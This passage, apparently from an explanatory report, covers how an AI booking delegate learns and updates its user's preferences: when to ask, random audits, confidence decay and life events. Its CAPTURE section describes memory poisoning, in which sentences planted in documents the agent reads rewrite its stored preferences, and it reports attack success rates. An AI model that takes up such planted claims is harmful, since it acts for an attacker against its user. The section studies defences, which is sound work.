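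4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into a plain question with example articles.
5. The model shifts towards the weights that fit the user's answer, and the process repeats.

The predicted chance that the user prefers one option depends on the gap between the two options' scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1.4 gives 80%. Suppose a delegate adds 2 points to the 11:00 for a full night's sleep and subtracts 0.6 for a tight connection. The gap is 1.4, so it predicts with 80% confidence that she prefers the 11:00. On a day when the 11:00 runs direct, the 0.6 penalty doesn't apply. The same weights then give a gap of 2, and the delegate is 88% confident without asking a new question.

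About 40 people tried each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing an article from each of 15 pairs. The full system learned their tastes faster than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions. Current models may be better at both tasks. Recent work tries to teach language models the statistical method directly. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to imitate a Bayesian teacher, including writing out its estimate of a user's film tastes and a score for every film before it recommends one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses five rounds of flight recommendations, with the belief after each round as the starting point for the next.

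In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B to ask better questions and built the cooking simulation on which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later tested REVOIR. A teacher model that knew the user's preferences chose the right next step, and the student model wrote a question that might have helped it predict that step. The question went into the training data only if it made the student more likely to choose the teacher's step. The table shows the results for users who weren't in the training data.

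| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Trained to ask | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Knows the preferences already | 0 | 65.5% |

Even the agent that knew the preferences satisfied only two-thirds of them, because it forgot steps such as buttering the toast. The other four agents started each breakfast knowing nothing about the user, and Patel and colleagues left the reuse of earlier answers to future work. By their figures, each user has about 14 preferences, of which about 5.5 apply to any one of the eight tasks. Over eight breakfasts, an agent without a memory would need about 44 answers (8 × 5.5), while one that remembered earlier answers would need about 14.

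### This train or every train

A delegate can ask its user about one case ("The 07:00 or the 11:00?") or ask for a rule ("Always the later train if it arrives before noon?"). The rule question takes her longer to answer, say 5 minutes, because she has to think about trips she isn't taking. If her answer cuts the delegate's error rate from 20% to 5% on twenty trips, and each wrong booking takes 10 minutes to fix, it saves 30 minutes (20 × 0.15 × 10).

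The delegate could wrongly treat the rule as certain. Suppose she would follow her rule on 90% of trips. When rebooking is easy, the delegate should follow it, because doing so loses only 1 minute on average. When rebooking is hard, following the rule loses 6 minutes on average, while asking takes 3. The delegate should therefore record her answer as a 90% prediction and keep asking when the stakes are high.

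People often describe their own preferences badly. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, and the rankings were a poor guide to which articles they chose. A traveller may say that price matters most and then pay £20 extra for a direct train. General answers also tend to describe ordinary circumstances, so an agent can apply a true answer too widely. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Kate tells her agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea, but the agent brings her a Coke.

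Phones provide a measure of how often this happens. Android 6.0 asks the user the first time an app wants a type of data, such as her location, and applies her answer to later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people whose phones asked them once a day whether they would have allowed a recent request. They used each person's first answer about an app and a type of data to predict that person's later answers about the same pair.

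| | Share of people | Later answers predicted correctly (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or refused nearly everything | 53% | 93.3% |
| Varied their answers | 47% | 64.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% |

The people who varied their answers considered things like whether the app was on the screen at the time. But asking separately about apps on the screen and in the background raised the number of questions from 12.3 to 15.8 per person without improving this group's accuracy, which stayed at 64.3%.

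A delegate could start by asking about individual cases and propose a rule only when the answers agree. It can also base the rule on the user's record: "You took the later train on 14 of your last 16 trips, and both exceptions were Mondays. Shall I always book it, except on Mondays?" Checking a specific claim is easier for her than describing herself from scratch.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

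A delegate that asks only when it is unsure collects answers only about doubtful decisions. Suppose it asks whenever its confidence is below 90%. Those answers can show whether its 70% predictions are right 70% of the time, but not whether its 95% predictions are right 95% of the time or 75%. If the user doesn't complain about its confident mistakes, its record won't show them. Liang and colleagues saw this in the agent that could learn only from answers, which rarely asked once it had written confident notes about a user, even when the notes were consistently wrong.

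In a related problem called apple tasting, an inspector learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that a learner in this position may be unable to observe its own losses. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the delegate's version, in which a system learns the right answer only when it declines to decide and asks instead. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, a system making *T* decisions can limit its mistakes to *T*<sup>μ</sup> if it asks roughly *T*<sup>1−μ</sup> more questions than the best rule that, in hindsight, makes no mistakes. No method can improve on these growth rates. Ignoring constant factors, a system making 10,000 decisions could limit its mistakes to 100 by asking about 100 extra questions, or to 10 by asking about 1,000.

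### Checking a random share of confident decisions

The remedy is for the delegate to also ask about a few of its confident decisions, chosen at random. If it picked the ones it was least sure of, the answers wouldn't represent its confident decisions as a whole. It should ask before acting and without showing its prediction, because a user who sees "I'll book the 11:00, OK?" may agree without thinking.

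The number of checks depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the true error rate is *e*, an estimate from *n* random checks has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). To estimate a 10% error rate to within 5 points, the delegate needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 138,

or about 140 questions. At 3 minutes each, they take the user 7 hours. The checks recover some of this time by catching mistakes. On easily rebooked trains, each check prevents an expected loss of 1 minute, so the net burden is under 5 hours. If the delegate checks 5% of its confident decisions, it has to make 2,800 of them to collect 140 answers.

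*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses random checks to adjust when it asks. The system always asks when its confidence is below a threshold, and otherwise asks with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, each mistake found by a random check counts as 20, because about 19 others went unseen. The user also sets a target for the share of wrong predictions that may go ahead without review, such as 10%. With a step size of 0.01, a mistake found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.17 (0.01 × (0.95 − 0.10)/0.05). A wrong prediction that the system asked about because its confidence was below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001 (0.01 × 0.10).

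The method comes with a guarantee that holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The gap between the actual share of mistakes that go ahead and the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/checking probability) / expected number of wrong predictions.

With these settings, the bound is 120 divided by the number of wrong predictions. A delegate that makes 100 wrong predictions a year would have a bound of 1.2 after one year, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take 12 years. A company whose users' delegates make 100,000 wrong predictions a year would have a bound of about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would apply to all its users together, not to each one. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and they offer another error measure for that case. They also assume that the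 reviewer is always right, and they tested the method on tasks such as screening harmful requests, not on personal preferences.

### Whether one person can answer 140 questions

Participants in Wijesekera and colleagues' study answered an average of 32 random questions each, at one a day. At that rate, collecting 140 answers would take more than four months, and the user's preferences might change before the delegate had finished measuring its errors.

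One person can answer enough questions for a rougher test. Suppose a delegate is 95% confident in its predictions, and its user spends an hour answering 20 randomly chosen questions to check them. If three or more predictions are wrong, the delegate stops relying on its confidence. A delegate that is right 80% of the time fails this test 79% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time fails 8% of the time. A delegate that is right 90% of the time still passes about two times in three, so the test detects only serious overconfidence.

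That is enough when a train is easy to rebook, because the delegate should then act as long as its error rate is below 30%. When a train is hard to rebook, the limit is 5%, and even 140 checks would often not show whether the delegate meets it, so it is simpler to keep asking about those trains.

The delegate's maker can also pool answers. If 140 users each answer one check, the maker can estimate the delegate's average error rate to within 5 percentage points. But an average of 10% could mean that the delegate is wrong 5% of the time for nine users in ten and 55% of the time for the tenth. Di Cursi and colleagues' results suggest that the tenth user would be someone with unusual tastes, who most needs the delegate to ask.

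As a compromise, the maker can start from the pooled rate and let each user's own answers gradually outweigh it. Suppose the maker counts the pooled 10% as 20 answers, two of them wrong. If a user's own 20 checks include six mistakes, the estimate for her is (2 + 6)/40, or 20%, which is between the pooled 10% and her own 30%. After another 100 checks that include 30 mistakes, it would be about 27%.

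The phone study suggests how much a person's own earlier answers improve predictions. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model on everyone's decisions, the circumstances of each request and people's habits, such as how they locked their phones. It predicted 83.9% of the median participant's answers, no better than reusing her first answer. When they replaced the habits with a record of how often each person had refused similar requests, accuracy rose to 92.2%. For people who varied their answers, it rose from 69.5% to 75.5%.

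## How a delegate can tell that its picture of the user is out of date

Random checks and pooled error rates measure how accurate a delegate has been, which is a good guide to its next booking only if its user stays the same. Suppose a user took the 11:00 train on 58 of her last 60 trips to Leeds, so her delegate is 97% confident that she wants it again. In June she starts a new job in Leeds that begins at nine in the morning. The delegate is as confident as before because it relies on her past trips, but it now has a stale user model, one that was accurate until the person or her circumstances changed.

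The delegate won't find the problem by rechecking the old data, because those data do support the 11:00. It can also make the problem worse by counting its own bookings as evidence of what she wants. If it books the 11:00 and she grumbles but doesn't correct it, her record shows one more trip on that train.

### Four reasons an entry can be wrong

| What happened | Example | What the delegate should do |
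|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Over a year, she minds early starts less and less | Give recent choices more weight |
| A break after a life event | She moves, has a baby, falls ill or changes jobs | Ask again about the choices the event could affect |
| A temporary exception | She takes the 07:00 for a week while a colleague is away | Follow it for the week and keep the old entry |
| A false entry | A web page the delegate read contained the words "this user always travels first class" | Remove it |

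One booking on the 07:00 fits any of the first three. If the delegate treats an exception as a lasting change, it books the wrong train when the colleague returns, and if it treats a lasting change as an exception, it goes back to the 11:00 too soon. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tracks users' interests over time, notes that a sudden spike of interest can likewise be a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest.

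### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a preference has two options and flips with probability *q* each month. A prediction is right next month if it is right now and the preference doesn't flip, or if it is wrong now and the preference does flip. Starting from confidence *p*<sub>0</sub>, the confidence after *n* months is

*p<sub>n</sub>* = ½ + (*p*<sub>0</sub> − ½) × (1 − 2*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

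Suppose a user's preference has a 5% chance of flipping each month and the delegate starts out 98% confident that it knows the preference. Its confidence falls to 93% after one month, 71% after eight and 69% after nine. When rebooking is easy, a mistake wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 3, so the delegate should ask again once its confidence drops below 70%, in month nine. When rebooking is hard, the cutoff is 95%, and it should ask after one month.

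The flip rate matters as much as the stakes. The table shows how long confidence takes to fall from 98% to the cutoff.

| Chance of a flip each month | Mistake wastes 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 8 months | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 4 months | 4 weeks | 9 days |

Month nine is the right time to ask only if the answer affects a single trip. If she travels once a month and never reports a mistake, an answer also improves later trips. Asking every four months then takes an average of 1.6 minutes per trip, counting both the questions and the wrong bookings, compared with 2.1 minutes for asking every nine months.

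New evidence raises confidence again. If she books the 11:00 herself in month six, the delegate's confidence returns to 98%, assuming that she books her preferred train 95% of the time. If the delegate books it and she says nothing, the evidence is weaker, and confidence rises from 76% to 86%, assuming that she reports half of the delegate's mistakes.

The formula assumes that flips are independent and equally likely every month and in both directions. But someone who starts working at nine doesn't have a 5% chance each month of going back to the 11:00. With more than two options, confidence can also fall below one half.

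Long-term evidence suggests that preferences don't change at a constant rate. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* found a correlation of 0.42 between what people wanted in a partner and what they wanted 13 years later. Earlier studies found a higher correlation after five months, but about the same correlation after three years. If preferences changed at a constant rate, the correlation would have kept falling between three and 13 years. Some preferences probably last for decades while others change within months, so a delegate needs a different rate of change for each kind.

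### What life events do to preferences

The best measurements for everyday choices come from Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, who surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, from 1 to 7. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least a set amount. This is how often that happened over 470 events:

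| Minimum move | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The 3-point row is meant to show the rate of real change, but the study left out cancelled events, so it has no baseline for how much the ratings would have moved anyway. People in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions differently two weeks apart without any event. The study's participants were also mostly under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training. They chose the events themselves, and a planned new experience is usually a smaller matter than a birth or a serious illness.

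These figures give a rough estimate of how much an event should lower the delegate's confidence. When an event counted, about 2.6 of the six ratings moved, so a given preference had about an 8% chance of a large move (0.175 × 2.6/6). If every such move reversed her choice, the delegate's confidence would fall from 98% to about 91%. It should then check with her about the train that is hard to rebook, but not the one that is easy to rebook.

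Studies of how preferences change after major events mostly concern major decisions, such as medical care and having children. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* interviewed frail older people repeatedly and found that changes in what they wanted usually followed a new awareness of their own health. Family support, long-term goals and a slow recovery tended to keep preferences stable. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found 33 studies of why such preferences change or last, some of which compared people's answers before and after a change in circumstances. *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences* describes the number of children people want as something that changes, partly in response to their experience of earlier births. These studies support asking again after a major event, but they don't measure how often people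 change their minds about smaller choices, such as which train to take.

### Whether models let go of an old preference

Li and colleagues also used their survey to build a test for language models. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. When a preference changed, the user mentioned the life event that caused the change but not the new preference. For example, a restaurant owner who had liked comforting stories when she was upset later wanted step-by-step plans. The model then chose the best of five replies, one of which suited the old preference.

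The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, while guessing would score 20%. All 25 picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong replies, though the difference was small (29.2% of wrong answers on average, against 25%). The models averaged 25.1% when a preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't, so most of the failure wasn't specific to changed preferences. The researchers had removed questions that models could answer without the history, which lowered all the scores.

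They also tested two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models' main difficulty was inferring the new preference from the event, not finding the right conversations, since giving them only those conversations didn't help. People could usually infer it. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases, though they had much less to read than the models.

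In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested facts as well as preferences. In one of their 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions that he has broken his leg. The new information either replaced the old fact directly, as when someone sets up utilities in another city, or undermined it indirectly, as the broken leg does. They asked each model whether the old fact still held. They also asked for help in a way that assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?") and for help that mentioned neither fact, such as a commuting plan for the week.

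| Correct responses | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the old fact no longer holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Rejects a request that assumes it | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Uses the new information unprompted | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of the existing systems. Whenever new information arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, decides which old entries to keep, replace or block, and looks for entries that the change affects indirectly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though GPT-4o-mini is a small older model. But most of CUPMem's lead over Gemini comes from the second row, and a user with a broken leg is unlikely to ask for a plan that assumes he still cycles. CUPMem did worse than Gemini on the third row, which is closest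 to a delegate's work.

A memory that only adds entries handles change especially poorly. When Chao and colleagues examined one such system, it had retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but it still answered 99% of those requests wrongly. In the case of one user, which *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) chose as an illustration, a memory that kept a single edited summary crossed out her old taste for spicy food and pork. It did better over her 20 tasks than a memory that searched past records. *PersonaMem-v3* reports a better result for a newer model, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, which scored 79.9% on tracking changed preferences but still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

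### A change of mind or a planted sentence

The September 2026 paper *CAPTURE* asks how an agent can adapt to its user without letting other people rewrite its memory. Suppose an agent has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads that she now wants short summaries with no code. She may have become a manager, she may want brevity only in certain meetings, or she may be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. An attacker may also have put the sentence in a document that the agent read.

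Two simple rules are to trust the most recent statement and to trust only what arrives through the user's own channel. The researchers prove that any rule using only timing and source has a minimum total error:

share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ measures how much real and planted claims differ in timing and source when the attacker makes them as similar as possible. The estimated difference was 0.335 on 480 matched pairs with one fixed attacker, so the rates of accepting planted claims and rejecting real changes had to add up to at least 66.5%. The source rule accepted 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of real changes, which together are almost exactly that minimum.

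The CAPTURE system instead uses the whole history. For each new claim, it keeps the old entry, replaces it, adds a new one, limits an entry to one setting, quarantines the claim or asks the user. A quarantined claim can't affect any response, and the system drops it after 14 days unless other evidence supports it. Replacing a long-standing preference takes at least two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session.

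The researchers tested it on 480 simulated episodes of 12 to 20 events each.

| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that changed a response | Harmless remarks stored as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Replace whatever a new claim contradicts | 81.5% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
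| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, since the simpler model performed almost as well as CAPTURE. The source rule failed most often when a user pasted document text into the conversation without noticing a planted sentence. In those cases, 43.6% of attacks succeeded against the source rule, compared with 17.5% against CAPTURE.

CAPTURE's security advantage disappeared when attackers had a copy of its weights and could try 32 wordings of each claim. Their success rate against CAPTURE rose to 24.7%, compared with 22.1% against the source rule, a difference that could be chance. In 240 attacks by 12 outside testers, the success rate against CAPTURE was 18.3%, the lowest of the five methods tested. In replayed conversations of 40 real people, collected over two to three weeks and with planted claims added afterwards, CAPTURE let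 12% of the claims through and the source rule 15%, which could also be chance. The simulated episodes are weak evidence about changes over months because the median gap between their events was eight hours.

Without the option to ask the user, attacks succeeded 5 points more often and the system followed 3.6 points fewer real changes. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question at 0.094 and found that 8% of the simulated answers were wrong. By the paper's theorem, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of error exceeds the sum of these two numbers, 17.4%. The researchers warn that this threshold is only an illustration, because their penalty isn't in the theorem's units. The theorem also assumes that real and planted claims are equally likely and that an attacker can't tamper with the user's answer. The system doesn't apply the theorem, and instead asks when its six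 options look about equally good, at most once per 12 interactions and regardless of the stakes.

A delegate can apply the theorem to a preference that may have gone out of date. If the user's answers are wrong 5% of the time, the cutoff for the easy train falls from 70% to 65%, so the delegate next asks in month twelve instead of month nine.

### Signs that something has changed

The cheapest sign is a rise in corrections. A change-point test compares how likely the recent record would be if the preference had changed and if it hadn't. Suppose the user corrects 5% of bookings while the delegate's picture is accurate, and 50% after a change, because she doesn't report every mistake. Each correction then multiplies the odds of a change by 10 (0.50/0.05), and each uncorrected booking multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.50/0.95). Starting from a 5% chance of a change:

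- one correction raises it to 34%;
- two corrections in a row raise it to 84%;
- one correction followed by two quiet trips leaves it at 13%.

After one correction, the delegate's confidence that the user wants the 11:00 train is at most 66%, just below the cutoff for booking the easy train without asking. It should ask her whether the correction was a one-off. If she never corrects the delegate, this test can't detect that its picture of her is out of date, so it needs to check with her at random.

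A user's own choices can also show that the delegate's picture of her is out of date. *MEMOIR* (2026), which recommends products from Amazon reviews, compares the mix of categories a person buys, her average rating and the share of items that are new to her from one period to the next. The paper suggests that its method may work less well for people who switch back and forth than for people who move steadily in one direction, but it didn't test this. A delegate that makes all of a user's bookings also has few of her own choices to compare.

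A user sometimes states a change outright. Liang and colleagues' system prompts a language model to look in her feedback for phrases such as "used to like X, but" and to ignore conditional ones such as "I like X when tired". This wouldn't catch the new job, because she would mention the job but not the train.

The delegate can look for the event itself, such as a new address, a different employer in her email signature or a nursery in her diary. One event can affect several entries. A new address changes her nearest station, which changes the trains worth considering. *PACMI* (2026) tests chains like this, in which new evidence undermines one memory, then a second that depends on it, then a decision based on the second. Models are poor at inferring new preferences from events, so when the delegate notices one, it should ask her before switching trains.

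A delegate can lower its confidence in a recorded preference as time passes, even without any sign that the preference has changed. In CAPTURE, confidence halves after about 69 days without new supporting evidence for stable preferences, 7 days for those tied to a setting and 1.4 days for passing goals. CAPTURE uses these rates because they worked best on simulated users, and a real traveller's seat preference may last much longer than 69 days.

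### Watching for changes and asking again

To detect a life event early, a delegate has to read the messages, purchases and diary entries where it first appears. A delegate that notices a pregnancy from its user's shopping could ask about her travel at the right time, but she may not have told anyone yet, and the question might appear on a shared screen. CAPTURE's reference version does not store guesses about protected attributes, which often include pregnancy and disability. That protects the user, but it also stops the delegate from recording some of the events most likely to change what she wants.

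Expiry dates avoid this problem, but the delegate learns of changes later. If it asks every four months and she travels monthly, a change leads to 1.5 wrong bookings on average before the next question. When rebooking is easy, they waste 15 minutes, which is too little to justify reading her medical messages. Watching is easier to justify when each mistake wastes an hour, but asking before every such trip would also solve the problem.

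*TransMem* (2026) recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what an agent remembers, and keeping sensitive memories on users' own devices or in storage they control. Local storage makes it harder for the delegate's maker to pool records across users, and pooling is the easiest way to estimate how often each kind of preference changes.

Asking again also takes the user's time, and people delegate partly to stop thinking about settled matters. If a delegate stores 100 preferences and asks about each every four months, its user answers 300 questions a year, which takes 15 hours at 3 minutes each. The delegate can avoid most of these questions by asking only when a preference next matters and the user's recent choices haven't confirmed it. If an action is easy to reverse, the delegate can act on the old assumption and check it in the notice: "Booked the 11:00, as usual. Still right?"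 After a life event, one question can cover many preferences: "You mentioned a new job in Leeds. Should I change how I book your travel?"

A user's wish not to be asked can change. After an agent sends a message too early, for example, its user may want to approve every message. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn such wishes from four simulated users over 99 sessions each. The users differed in when they wanted the agent to clarify, confirm or act alone, and some had one rule for work and another for home. Five of each user's wishes changed during the sessions. Agents with memory systems that search past records did no better than agents with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better but applied wishes in the wrong setting. For example, it might message a user's family without asking because she lets it act alone at work.
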